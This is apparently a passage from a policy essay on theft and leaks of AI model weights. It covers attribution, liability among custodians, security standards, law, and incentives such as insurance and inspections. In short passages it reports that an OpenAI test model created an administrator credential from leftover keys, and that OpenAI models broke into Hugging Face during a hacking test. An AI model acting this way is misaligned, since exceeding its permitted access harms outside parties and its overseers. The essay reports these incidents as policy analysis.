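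The closest thing to a confirmed theft since that report's cut-off in December 2025 is a break-in at Fireworks AI, an American company that runs models for more than 10,000 customers. Fireworks discovered it on 6 October 2026. On 9 November it confirmed that the intruders had reached some customers' "secrets, datasets and incomplete models", according to Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026). A Taiwanese news report, *警惕AI資安風險* (林, 2026), describes the last item as incomplete model weights. The phrase could mean half-trained models or only parts of files, and access does not prove that the intruders took anything they could run. Nobody has reported that they got a leading developer's finished model.

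Fireworks reported that, in a second incident on 24 October, intruders reached its development machines through an outside cloud provider. Investigators linked the first break-in to a well-known criminal group that was after money (Greig, 2026, *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*).

Access logs record which account opened a file, when, and how much data left the company's systems, so they can reveal a theft even if the stolen copy never appears. In this case, however, the intruders in early October used Fireworks' own internal credentials, so some of their activity may have looked like an employee's. Fireworks said at first that it had detected no unauthorised access to customers' models or datasets, and took about five weeks to correct that statement.

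A log entry may not identify a person. During a test at OpenAI in 2026, an AI model found key material left behind by earlier AI agents and used it to create a new administrator credential, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). The company that lost the weights usually holds the logs, so outsiders have to trust it to report them honestly, just as they would have to trust a government searching its own library of nuclear samples.

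### Theft and distillation

Companies can also copy much of what a model does without taking its weights, by training a new model on its answers. This is called distillation. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) calls it a legitimate technique that AI companies routinely use on their own models, but accuses three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using it on Claude in breach of Anthropic's terms. Anthropic counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

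In September three American security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, made a broader accusation in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). They added Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI to the list of accused companies, and said the six companies had extracted billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. According to the agencies, Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train its Kimi-K3 model. The companies allegedly sent requests through "transfer stations", intermediaries that hide who sent them.

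Some details of the advisory are hard to reconcile. The agencies say that DeepSeek trained its R1 and V3 models by distilling GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, among others, between late 2024 and mid-2025. But OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 that September, months after R1 came out. The agencies may have meant later DeepSeek models. They also list GPT-oss-20b among the models that Moonshot distilled, though OpenAI had published its weights for anyone to use. These problems don't refute the main accusation, which Anthropic's counts of accounts partly support, but they are a reason to want more of the evidence published.

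Detecting distillation also requires different evidence from detecting theft. A distilled model starts from its own random numbers, so Zhu and colleagues treat it as independent of its teacher, and Thakur and Khoury's score for such models is close to zero. These tests can therefore provide evidence that weights were copied, but they can't rule out distillation.

The developer's records are the obvious place to look for distillation, because the copier has to ask the model millions of questions. A developer can also put a statistical pattern into its model's answers. *Watermarking across Modalities* reports that a new model trained on those answers picks up traces of the pattern, which the developer can detect with about 1,000 queries to the new model, without seeing its weights. Watermarking works only if the developer added the pattern before the copying began.

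### Connecting a model to a harm

A nuclear explosion always leaves debris, some of it from the bomb's own fuel. An AI model used in an attack, however, can stay on the attacker's computer. The victim then receives only the model's output, such as a command or an email, which a different model or a person might also have produced.

In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. The company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes a log of more than 17,000 actions by the attacker. Staff used an AI model of their own to reconstruct the timeline and work out which credentials the intruders had touched. They still did not know which model the agents ran on, or even whether it was an open-weight model or one that a company offered online.

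Five days after the disclosure, OpenAI said that its own models had broken into Hugging Face while trying to solve an internal test of hacking ability, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). In August Axios reported that two models were involved, GPT-5.6 Sol and one that OpenAI used only for research. OpenAI could identify the models because they were running in its own tests. If thieves had run stolen weights on their own machines, no developer would have had a record of the attack.

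Text that a model writes contains some evidence of its origin, but investigators need a lot of text or a lot of computing to use it. Kuditipudi and colleagues first counted phrases that the text shared with the developer's training data. This method needed several hundred thousand tokens, and they judged it infeasible for short texts such as social media posts. They then retrained copies of the model on the last part of its data in a different order, to test whether the original assigned the text an unusually high probability compared with the copies.

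With 640 tokens from a model of 7 billion weights, the second method gave a typical p-value of about 0.001, but in a quarter of the trials it was above 0.06, which is weak evidence. In experiments with much smaller models, the method lost its power after moderate fine-tuning, even with 32,000 tokens. An attack log may be even harder to trace, since many commands have a standard form that allows little variation in wording.

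Investigators would probably have to rely on seized computers, payment records and informers, much as Lieber and Press expect them to after a terrorist attack. If police found the weights on the attacker's machine, they could compare them directly with developers' models and look for an identifying mark.

Anyone who traced leaked weights to their developer would still have to ask whether the theft made a difference to the attack. Terrorists cannot build a nuclear bomb without fissile material, but a hacker without a stolen model could use another one. Suppose, with invented figures, that an attack succeeds 80 per cent of the time with the stolen model and 60 per cent with the best open-weight model, and that any attack that works with the weaker model also works with the stronger. After a successful attack with the stolen model, the chance that the open-weight model would have failed is 25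 per cent (20 ÷ 80). If the open-weight model would succeed 5 per cent of the time, that chance rises to 94 per cent. The case for blaming the leak is therefore strongest soon after thieves take a leading model, and weakens as freely available models catch up.

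## Deciding who answers for leaked weights and what care is owed

Even if a stolen model clearly made an attack possible, several organisations may have held copies of it, and any of them could have let the thieves in. Responsibility for nuclear material is easier to trace, because states own it or license the companies that hold it. An American company generally needs a federal licence to possess enriched uranium, and civil fissile material in the European Union formally belongs to Euratom, the EU's nuclear community. Nobody needs a licence to hold model weights, and no public register lists the copies.

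### The possible custodians

Four kinds of organisation could answer for a leak:

- The developer trained the model, knows most about what it can do and decides who else gets a copy.
- The cloud or data-centre operator controls the machines that run the model.
- A customer or government may run a copy of its own.
- The state with jurisdiction usually holds no copy, but it can set security rules, vet staff and warn companies about foreign spies.

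One developer's models can involve all four. According to Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, its main commercial models run on Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds, among other places. Claude Gov, a version for American national security work, runs in Amazon's clouds for secret and top-secret material, and Anthropic did not monitor its use. If those weights leaked, Anthropic, Amazon and the US government could each blame the other two.

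A cloud operator may also compete with the developer whose weights it holds. In its policy, Anthropic promised to protect weights against corporate espionage teams. An online critique, *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, argues that this has to include such teams at Google, Microsoft and Amazon. Guarding a file from the owner of the computer that stores it is difficult. Confidential computing is a partial remedy that keeps the weights encrypted except inside a protected part of the hardware. RAND (2024), an American research organisation, considered this feasible in the near term but not yet ready for production. If it worked well, the operator would hold only an unreadable copy and would bear much less responsibility for a leak.

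Stray copies are another problem. In *Security*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, the speaker said that researchers sometimes still kept weights on their own laptops, though this was becoming less common. RAND warns that one poorly guarded copy can defeat an otherwise thorough system. Suppose, with invented figures, that the developer and three cloud operators each have a 1 per cent chance a year of losing the weights, and a careless customer has a 10 per cent chance. The chance that at least one loses them is 1 − 0.99⁴ × 0.9, or about 13.5 per cent. Perfect security at the developer would reduce this only to 12.7 per cent, but refusing the customer a copy would reduce it to 3.9 per cent.

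This is a reason to hold the developer responsible first, even for a leak elsewhere, since it chose who got copies. Nuclear liability treaties similarly direct accident claims to the plant's operator, so that victims don't have to work out which supplier was at fault. The developer could then recover the money from a careless customer under their contract. That would be harder with a government customer, which might refuse to let the developer inspect its security.

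### RAND's five security levels

A court or regulator needs a standard of care to decide whether a custodian was careless. The common starting point is the scale of security levels (SLs) in RAND's 2024 report, *Securing AI Model Weights*. Its researchers interviewed about 30 experts from government, AI companies and the security industry. The researchers listed 38 ways to steal weights, from cracking passwords to bribery and armed break-ins, and estimated how feasible each would be for five grades of attacker. Each security level is the protection needed against one grade of attacker and all weaker ones.

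| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Some of the added measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and mass attacks with no particular target | Multifactor login, access logs |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attacks | Weights on servers only, tracking of all copies |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies and disgruntled employees | Approval by several people for sensitive access, two independent layers of security |
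| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hacking groups | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave, four independent layers |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Storage with no connection to outside networks, eight independent layers |

The hardware limit at SL4 relies on the files being large. If a model fills two terabytes and only one megabyte a second can leave the system, a thief needs about 23 days to copy it, which gives the defenders time to notice. Some of RAND's experts thought this measure extremely useful, while others thought it ineffective and likely to obstruct legitimate work.

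The experts RAND consulted largely agreed about security levels SL1 and SL2, but much less about SL4 and SL5. Some believed that SL3 would stop every attacker, while others believed that no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. A court could therefore treat SL2 as a minimum with some confidence, but expert witnesses would probably contradict each other about SL4. RAND judged SL5 impossible to achieve in 2024 and thought it would probably require help from national security agencies.

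RAND did not intend the levels as a compliance standard. Other researchers have since started to write one for the highest level, in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*. But *AI Security Priorities* still treats the lack of agreed standards as a weakness across the field and calls for work on what SL3 to SL5 should require in practice.

### What developers promise

Until such standards exist, developers mostly write their own. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) counts 12 companies that published or updated a safety framework in 2025 and notes that most such efforts remain voluntary. Companies can also choose different security levels for the same danger. For models that could give substantial help with biological weapons, Google DeepMind's 2025 framework recommends roughly SL2, while Anthropic uses its own stricter standard, ASL-3.

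Anthropic's ASL-3 security standard should stop most non-state attackers, including cybercriminals, activist hackers and corporate spies. The company's February report lists ten controls, such as a second employee's approval for access to weights, limits on outgoing data and hourly logins for privileged accounts. The standard does not cover state programmes that specifically target the company, about ten non-state groups with state-level resources, or "sophisticated insiders".

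Anthropic applies that last phrase to any insider, not only a trained spy, who has lasting access to systems that process weights or can request temporary access. The exclusion therefore covers the employees best placed to steal a model. RAND's SL3 is meant to stop insiders, so despite the matching number, ASL-3 falls short of SL3 in this respect.

On 14 May 2025, Anthropic widened the exclusion, which had explicitly covered only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state, and called the change a minor revision. Eight days later the company released Claude Opus 4, its first model under ASL-3. The new wording may have been a more honest description of what the company's security could do, but the change also shows that a custodian that writes its own standard of care can lower it shortly before it applies.

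According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a summary on the security blog ai.rud.is, Anthropic still excluded state attackers who use previously unknown software flaws, and wrote that no frontier developer could yet stop them. Anthropic expected stopping attackers to get harder as it added data centres with uneven security and as attackers became more capable. It also expected thieves to want the weights more as it closed off other ways of copying its models. Anthropic's published report omits caveats about six of the ten controls without identifying which six, so outsiders can't judge how well the controls work.

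Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) recommends a higher standard for the industry than the company promises to meet alone. It recommends roughly SL4 for models that could replace the scarce specialists needed to develop new chemical or biological weapons, and for models that could automate AI research. Anthropic itself commits to at least ASL-3 for the first and to ambitious security research for the second. The company argues that if one careful developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* points out that the previous policy presented some of these recommendations as commitments Anthropic would keep whatever its competitors did.

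This argument may justify continuing to build models with less than SL4 security, but it doesn't settle who should pay if thieves take one. American courts don't accept common practice as a complete defence to negligence. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a federal appeals court found two tugboats unfit for sea because they had no working radios to receive storm warnings, even though most tug owners didn't supply them. A judge could similarly fault a developer for lacking an affordable control that its competitors also lacked. The case against the developer would be much weaker if nobody yet knew how to build the control.

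### Duties in law

Legislators have started to require security for weights, but they generally leave the level to the developer.

Article 55(1)(d) of the EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure. The article does not define "adequate". *Regulating AI Agents* explains that the Act also applies to foreign companies that put such models on the EU market. The paper expresses doubt that regulators have enough technical staff and money to supervise advanced AI, and concern about how far the Act relies on industry self-regulation.

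A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, adds some detail. Companies that sign it must state which attackers their security should stop, including insiders, and protect weights they have not released. They must also report a serious security breach, including the theft of weights, within five days of learning about it. A company that doesn't sign must still comply with the Act but can show this in another way.

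California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework that describes how they secure unreleased weights. The state can fine a developer for breaking its own framework, but a developer can comply with that part of the law by promising little and keeping that promise. Developers have to report stolen weights only if the theft results in death, injury or a catastrophe, so a theft that has not yet hurt anyone may stay secret during the weeks when a warning would be most useful.

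New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. As amended, it largely follows California's approach but sets a shorter reporting deadline and higher fines for repeated violations.

| Law | Security of weights | Reporting of theft | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | "Adequate" protection | Within 5 days for companies that sign the Code | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
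| California SB 53 | Published plan, which the developer must follow | Within 15 days, if the theft causes death, injury or a catastrophe | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | Published plan, much as in California | Within 72 hours, for similar incidents | $1 million, or $3 million for repeat violations |

Congress had passed no comparable federal law by early December 2026. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) describes three proposals, each of which would create a regulator in the Commerce Department. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act contains no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company released an advanced model, but a model can be stolen before its release. The draft SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against other people, which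 is different from liability for what a thief deliberately does with a stolen copy.

Anthropic (2026) has also proposed federal rules that would require developers to test their models for a defined set of catastrophic risks, show how they had reduced those risks, publish the results and answer to an agency with power to act. If the rules covered weight theft, the agency could reject a weak security plan, whereas California can currently only punish a developer that does not follow its own plan.

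### Whether a state answers for a private firm's leak

If weights stolen from an American company helped someone attack another country, that country might blame the United States, but a private company's carelessness does not normally count as the state's own act. The case against the United States would be much stronger if American officials ran a copy and lost it.

If the weights leaked from a private company, the injured country would have to rely on the duty of due diligence. In the Corfu Channel case, Albania's liability depended on what it must have known. The American government certainly knows that foreign spies want model weights, and developers have told it publicly that they can't stop the best spies. But the injured country would have a stronger case if American intelligence agencies had seen the intruders and failed to warn the company, because the government would then have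 known that a theft was happening, not just that one was possible.

The duty is also uncertain in cyberspace. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017), an influential but unofficial guide by legal experts, says a state must act against a harmful cyber operation on its territory once it knows about it. Most of its experts rejected a general duty to prevent such operations. Thieves would probably run a stolen model in another country anyway. A separate set of International Law Commission articles deals with prevention, but only for activities that threaten harm through their "physical consequences", and a copied file fits that description poorly.

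No treaty yet requires states to license the holders of powerful models, count copies, meet a security level or tell other countries about a theft. The Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI is about human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Security Council Resolution 1540 might cover a few models, because it requires states to secure technology that is on national control lists and could help make weapons of mass destruction. In January 2025 the US government added the weights of the most advanced closed models to its export control list. Four months later it announced that it was withdrawing the rule, which removed the best basis for arguing that the resolution covers models.

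Expecting a company to stop a foreign intelligence service on its own would also be harsh. *AI Security Priorities* recommends that governments share secret warnings with developers and help vet their staff. A government that refused such help would deserve some of the blame for a theft, though current law gives a foreign victim little chance of collecting damages.

### Comparing weights with fissile material

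The best-known AI proposal that borrows from nuclear policy is *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. They expect states to threaten to sabotage one another's AI projects to deter attempts at dominance. They also want controls like those on weapons of mass destruction to keep dangerous AI from terrorists.

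In their scheme, though, the closest counterpart to fissile material is the advanced computer chip, which governments can count and track. They treat weights more like secret weapon designs. A thief needs chips to run a stolen model, but that does little to prevent small-scale use. RAND estimated in 2024 that running a leading model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens.

*AI Security Priorities* lists a national deterrence strategy among its ten most important proposals. The United States would threaten sanctions and diplomatic penalties against states that stole weights or sabotaged AI systems. Gallucci and Corr wanted to threaten the state that lost nuclear material, whereas this strategy would threaten the thief. Companies that hold the weights would have duties too, since the government would define what they must do and what help they can expect. According to the paper, announcing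 such a policy is risky because calling models strategic assets signals to foreign spies that the models are valuable and perhaps poorly protected.

Critics object that AI capabilities get cheaper much faster than enriched uranium does. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, makes this argument in *Nonproliferation Is the Wrong Approach to AI Misuse* (2025). Suppose a model costs $100 million to train and the cost of matching it falls by two-thirds every year. After four years, matching it would cost about $1.2 million. Keeping the capability from everyone would then require controls on a huge number of ordinary companies and researchers. Toner proposes using the time before a capability spreads to prepare defences against it.

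Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor also reject non-proliferation in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They think it would be hard to enforce and would concentrate AI in a few organisations whose failure could do great damage. They would rather make society more resilient to misuse.

These objections are strong against treating weights like uranium for decades, but weaker against guarding a new model for a year. Toner's approach depends on some protection, because a theft soon after training would remove the time she wants to use.

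### When publishing the same model is legal

The hardest objection to punishing leaks is that a developer could be at fault for losing a model it could lawfully have published. Neither the EU nor California has an outright ban on publishing powerful weights, and SB 53's security provision covers only unreleased ones.

One answer is to base the duty on what a stolen model would add to what people can already download. RAND sees no value in securing individual copies of a model after its developer has published it, but says developers should consider before publishing whether the risks justify keeping control of the weights. The EU's Code similarly exempts a model from its security commitment if it is less capable than at least one model that anyone can download. The withdrawn American export rule also left out open-weight models and closed models weaker than the best open one. On this view,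 losing a model no better than a public one is not a reason for public punishment, though it may be a commercial disaster.

By the same reasoning, if a model is dangerous enough that its developer deserves punishment for losing it, publishing it should normally be illegal too, because publication gives it to every potential attacker at once. However, a developer that publishes a model can first test it, remove some dangerous knowledge and warn the companies whose software it could break into. Publication also gives defenders the model, whereas a thief may use it in secret. These differences could justify treating publication more leniently in borderline cases, but hardly for a model that could help a small group cause mass deaths.

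Defenders of open release reply that critics often assume this danger without measuring it. Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues, in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), argue for comparing an open model with what people could already do using existing tools such as web search. They found too little research to establish the added risk for many kinds of misuse, and credit open models with making independent research easier and spreading power more widely. The US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency recommended in July 2024 that the government monitor open models rather than restrict them. Both judgements predate the far more capable models of 2026, so they are weak evidence about the present danger. The comparison Kapoor and colleagues propose is still sensible, though, and a capability threshold depends on it.

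The two sides therefore disagree mainly about who should measure the added danger and what to do while the evidence is poor. Supporters of open release have reason to distrust thresholds written by closed developers, who would benefit if the law stopped competitors from giving similar models away. Thresholds can also miss important dangers. Anthropic's policy has thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by AI systems and automated research but, according to ai.rud.is, none for hacking. Yet Anthropic kept Claude Mythos 5 from general release because of its hacking ability.

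The blog's author also believes that the freely available GLM 5.3 is as capable as Mythos 5. That is an opinion rather than a test result, and the best open-weight models have generally been some months behind the best closed ones. If the author were right, there would be little public-safety reason to punish a theft of Mythos 5. The EU's exemption creates the same problem for regulators, because one foreign developer could end the Code's security duty for every weaker model, however dangerous, by publishing a stronger one.

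## Whether penalties would make custodians of weights more careful

A developer with a duty to guard its weights will spend more on security only if it expects to suffer for failing. The four conditions for the American nuclear warning also apply here: the developer has to hear the threat, and it has to expect that investigators will find the source of a leak, that it will be judged at fault, and that the response will hurt it. Writers on nuclear deterrence do not discuss weights, and most proposals for deterrence in AI aim to deter the thief, so the comparison between the two cases is largely inference.

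### Which conditions are easier to meet

A threat of penalties is easier to communicate to AI companies than the nuclear warning was, because that warning was meant to reach ministers, guards and smugglers across several continents. Only a handful of companies hold the most capable models, so a regulator could write to each of them, and their lawyers will read a statute that sets out the penalties. A small customer with its own copy of a model may be less attentive, though, and a vague word like "adequate" in the statute leaves even a large company unsure what it has to do.

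Stolen weights are harder to trace to their source than nuclear material, because the developer may never notice the theft and an attack made with the copy may leave no trace of the model. A careless custodian can therefore reasonably hope that nobody will connect it with the harm.

A court can judge a company's carelessness far better than outsiders can judge Pakistan's, because it can order the company to hand over its access logs, question its engineers under oath and send an expert to examine its systems. But if the thief was a leading intelligence service, the court may find that no affordable precaution would have helped.

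Freely available models also give the company a defence, which gets stronger as those models catch up. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* cites researchers who say China's embrace of open-weight models is closing the capability gap with the United States.

The clearest advantage over the nuclear case is that nobody has to risk a war to sue a company, fine it or refuse it a government contract. A government that relies on a developer for military or intelligence work may still hesitate to ruin it, much as the Bush administration hesitated to punish Pakistan over Khan. The company's assets also limit how much it can pay in fines and damages.

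### A company cannot lose more than it owns

Economists call people or firms judgment proof if they could not pay for all the harm they might cause. In *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986), Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, worked out how this affects safety. Someone with $30,000 treats a liability of $100,000 the same as one of $30,000. Shavell also gives the example of an electric utility with $100 million in assets whose nuclear plant could cause billions of dollars of damage. The utility may spend too little on safety, and it may also build a plant that it would not have built if it had to pay for the whole loss.

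In the simplest version of his model, *x* is the cost of taking care, *p*(*x*) the chance of an accident, *h* the harm and *y* the injurer's assets. The best level of care for society minimises *x* + *p*(*x*)*h*. An injurer whose assets are smaller than the harm minimises *x* + *p*(*x*)*y* instead. Each extra dollar of care saves the injurer less than it saves society, so the injurer spends too little on care.

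The earlier illustration shows how large the effect could be. A security package cut the yearly chance of a leak from 2 per cent to 0.5 per cent. With an 80 per cent chance of attribution, a 25 per cent chance of a response and a loss of $100 billion, the threat made the package worth $300 million a year. If the custodian is a company with only $5 billion, its loss stops there, and the package is worth

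0.015 × 0.8 × 0.25 × $5 billion = $15 million a year.

The package still costs $200 million. Even if investigators traced every leak and courts punished them all, the package would be worth only $75 million. With a 30 per cent chance of attribution, which may be more realistic for weights, it would be worth less than $6 million.

In *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan distinguish the judgment-proof injurer, who cannot pay the full damages, from the "disappearing defendant", whom nobody brings to court. A developer could be both. Courts can in principle make up for disappearing defendants by raising damages. If only one leak in five leads to a penalty, as in the illustration, a penalty five times as large restores the incentive to be careful. But raising the penalty from $100 billion to $500 billion gives a company with $5 billion no more reason to be careful,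 because it can pay neither amount.

Shavell found the problem less severe under a negligence rule, which does not hold a careful injurer liable. If the company were liable only when it lacked the package, buying it would remove an expected penalty of $20 million a year (2 per cent of $1 billion) instead of reducing it by $15 million. That saving is still only a tenth of the package's cost.

The cap matters much less for the largest custodians. Alphabet, Google's parent company, made a profit of about $100 billion in 2024. A younger developer may be valued at far more than $5 billion, but much of that value depends on investors' hopes for its future, and a disastrous leak could destroy those hopes before any court ruled.

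One of Shavell's remedies is to extend liability to someone with more money who can control the injurer. This supports holding developers responsible for leaks by their customers. It could also justify some liability for cloud operators, but only for the parts of security they control. It can also matter who pays within a firm. Pommey (2026) shows that when the people whose care prevents accidents cannot pay for the harm they cause, a regulator can no longer divide penalties among them however it likes. An engineer who leaves weights on a laptop could never pay for the consequences, so fining the engineer would do little unless the employer also had reason to supervise.

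### Insurance, inspections and public money

A government could require anyone who holds dangerous weights to insure against a leak. The requirement would be necessary because a company with $5 billion gains little from a policy that mostly covers damages it could never have paid.

*Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) shows that the effect of liability insurance on care depends on whether the insurer can observe how careful the policyholder is. For someone with $100,000 in assets and no insurance, lowering the chance of an accident by 0.1 percentage points saves $100 in expected liability. With $500,000 of insurance from a company that can observe the improvement, it saves $500 in premiums. If the insurer can't observe it, the premium stays the same and the policyholder has less reason to be careful than without insurance.

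Suppose the company holding the weights has to insure for the full $100 billion. An insurer that can verify the security package would charge a fair premium of $400 million a year without the package and $100 million with it, so the company would save $300 million in premiums by spending $200 million on the package. An insurer that can't verify it would charge the same premium either way, so the company would save nothing on premiums.

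Insurers could probably verify some precautions. Shavell expects safety devices to be easier to check than behaviour, such as how well a utility trains its operators. By the same reasoning, an insurer could check a hardware limit on outgoing data more easily than whether engineers read the access requests they approve. Insurers also have no confirmed thefts of leading models on which to base a premium.

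Insurers are also unlikely to sell $100 billion of cover. American reactor operators carry about $500 million of private insurance per site and share an industry pool that brings the total to roughly $16 billion. With that much cover, the security package would save a developer only $48 million a year in premiums. Requiring custodians to own large assets instead would keep out the companies least able to pay, but would also confine the best models to a few very large companies. Shavell adds that such a rule excludes some firms whose activity would do more good than harm.

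Fining companies for poor security before any leak occurs avoids most of these difficulties. Suppose an inspector visits every year, has a 50 per cent chance of noticing that a company lacks the security package, and can impose a fine of $400 million. The expected fine is $200 million, at least as much as the package costs. The company can afford the fine, and nobody has to detect a theft or trace an attack. The EU's maximum fine, 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, would reach $400 million for a company with sales of about $13.3 billion. California's maximum of $1 million per violation would be too small to have much effect.

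| Arrangement for a company with $5 billion | Yearly value of the $200 million package |
|---|---|
| Liability after a leak | $15 million |
| Liability only if the package was missing | $20 million |
| Full insurance, and the insurer can verify the package | $300 million |
| Full insurance, and the insurer cannot | Nothing |
| Liability, plus inspections and a $400 million fine | $215 million |
| Liability, with the government paying damages above $5 billion | $15 million |

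Inspections need a regulator with enough technical staff, which the EU may lack. *AI Security Priorities* lists better methods for auditing AI companies among its ten most important projects. Some of its contributors work for Irregular, which sells security assessments, and they disclose that such proposals could bring the company business. RAND asked outside reviewers to look for bias, and auditing methods are needed in any case because there are no agreed standards. Shavell points out that under regulation, a company that follows the rules still doesn't pay for the danger that remains, so it may train or distribute more dangerous models than it would if it bore the full risk.

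A government backstop for damages above $5 billion would help victims but would not change the company's behaviour, because the company could not pay those damages anyway. The government would improve security more by spending the money on security directly. If it paid half the cost of the package, and the company already valued the package at $100 million as protection for its own business, the additional $15 million from liability would make the package worth buying. *AI Security Priorities* recommends public investment of this kind for measures that companies cannot justify commercially.

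### Evidence from data-breach laws

Nobody has tested penalties for losing weights. The closest evidence comes from American laws on stolen personal data. California was the first state to require companies to tell customers about a breach. Its law took effect in 2003, and every state had a similar law by 2018. Legislators hoped that companies would improve their security to avoid losing customers and being sued.

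Murciano-Goroff (2019), in *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Increase Firms’ Investment*, looked for changes in security itself. He used archived records of the web-server software at 213,810 companies to compare those based in California with those elsewhere, before and after the state passed its disclosure law. The Californian companies ended up with software 1.8–2.8 per cent newer than it would otherwise have been, or about ten days newer in one comparison. Companies with older software suffered more breaches, but an improvement of ten days would prevent very few of them. Companies elsewhere with Californian customers also had to obey the law, so the true effect may have been somewhat larger.

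The threat of losing customers seems to have been weak. In September 2014 Home Depot, an American hardware chain, disclosed that thieves had taken 56 million payment card numbers. Hydari, Liang and Telang (2024), in *Sound and Fury, Signifying Nothing*, examined debit card purchases at 302 Home Depot stores over 20 weeks. They compared the 188 stores within three miles of a Lowe's, a rival chain, with the other 114, because angry customers of the first group could switch more easily. They found no difference in sales or visits. The sales data are too noisy to rule out a fall of about 16 per cent, but a fall in visits of more than about 5 per cent is unlikely.

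A developer's customers may have even less reason to leave after its weights are stolen than Home Depot's customers had after its data breach. Home Depot's customers had their own card details stolen, whereas most people harmed by a stolen model would not be the developer's customers.

Researchers disagree about whether these laws reduced breaches. In *Do US State Breach Notification Laws Decrease Firm Data Breaches?*, Vaaler and Greenwood (2023) compared breaches from 2005 to 2019 across the 50 states and the District of Columbia, which adopted their laws at different times. They found no significant change in the number of breaches or stolen records, even where the law let individuals sue. They call these precise findings of no effect, but their standard errors are consistent with anything from a 24 per cent fall in breaches to a 21 per cent rise. For laws with a right to sue, the range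 is from a 42 per cent fall to more than a doubling.

Buckman, Hashim and colleagues (2019), in *Fool Me Twice*, reached a more hopeful conclusion about lawsuits. They followed 4,622 firms that had already had one breach and found that a private right to sue cut later breaches by 0.054 per firm per year. They call this a 50 per cent reduction because their model estimates a rate of 0.108 for a state with none of the five rules they studied. The actual average in their sample was 0.036, which is less than the claimed reduction, so the size of the effect is not believable even if its direction is right. The estimated reduction fell to 0.039 when they allowed for a general trend over time.

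Both groups counted breaches that became public. A law that leads companies to report more of their breaches can look useless even when it improves security, and one that leads them to hide more can look effective when it isn't. Bisogni's *Proving Limits of State Data Breach Notification Laws* examined 445 notifications from 2014 and raised the problem of underreporting.

Identity theft is a partial check, because victims can report it themselves. Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti (2011), in *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft*, used several years of reports to the Federal Trade Commission, and Murciano-Goroff says they estimated a fall of 6.1 per cent. Vaaler and Greenwood also found a fall between 2005 and 2010, but none over the whole period to 2019. A fall doesn't prove that companies became more careful, since customers who hear about a breach can cancel their cards.

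The details of a law seem to matter too. Kesari (2024) applied a different statistical method to identity-theft reports since 2000 and found that the results depended on a law's provisions. According to Murciano-Goroff, companies invested more in encryption in states that excused them from reporting the loss of encrypted data. This suggests that a company is more likely to adopt a precaution if the law names and rewards it, which favours inspecting for specific controls over imposing a general duty to be careful.

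### Getting companies to admit a theft

A company that discovers its model has been stolen must decide whether to report it, much as a government must after a nuclear theft. But the company has less to gain from a search, because police might recover stolen uranium but can't recall a file that thieves may have copied again. Prompt reporting is still useful because other developers can look for the same intruders, cloud companies can watch for the model on their machines, and software makers can fix the weaknesses that the model is good at finding.

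Heavy penalties for leaks discourage companies from reporting thefts, especially because a company can't lose more than it has. Suppose a company worth $5 billion believes that if it hides a theft, there is a 30 per cent chance outsiders will find out. If the penalty for any leak is the full $5 billion, reporting costs the company $5 billion and silence costs it $1.5 billion on average. The government can't deter the cover-up with a further penalty, because the company would have nothing left to take. If the penalty is instead $500 million for a company that reports promptly and $5 billion for one that hides the theft, reporting costs $1 billion less than silence does on average.

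Some evidence supports leniency. Murciano-Goroff describes a 2016 study by Sullivan and Maniff, who found that data breach laws with a cap on civil penalties reduced identity theft more than those without one. He suggests that caps may make companies more willing to tell customers promptly about a breach, but less motivated to prevent one.

That conflict is easier to manage for weights than for uranium. If the penalty for a company that admits a theft is reduced to $500 million, liability makes the security package worth at most $7.5 million a year, down from $15 million. Both amounts are far smaller than the $200 million expected fine from inspections. A regulator could therefore use inspections to make companies prevent thefts, and leniency to get them to admit any that occur. This combination was not available with Pakistan, which would never have let foreigners inspect its storerooms.

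Leniency helps only if the company knows about the theft, and a company that fears what it would find may avoid looking. Inspectors would have to check that it keeps and reads its access logs. It would also help if breach notices gave the dates of both the breach and its detection, as Bisogni proposes, because a long gap is a sign of poor monitoring.

### Threats between states

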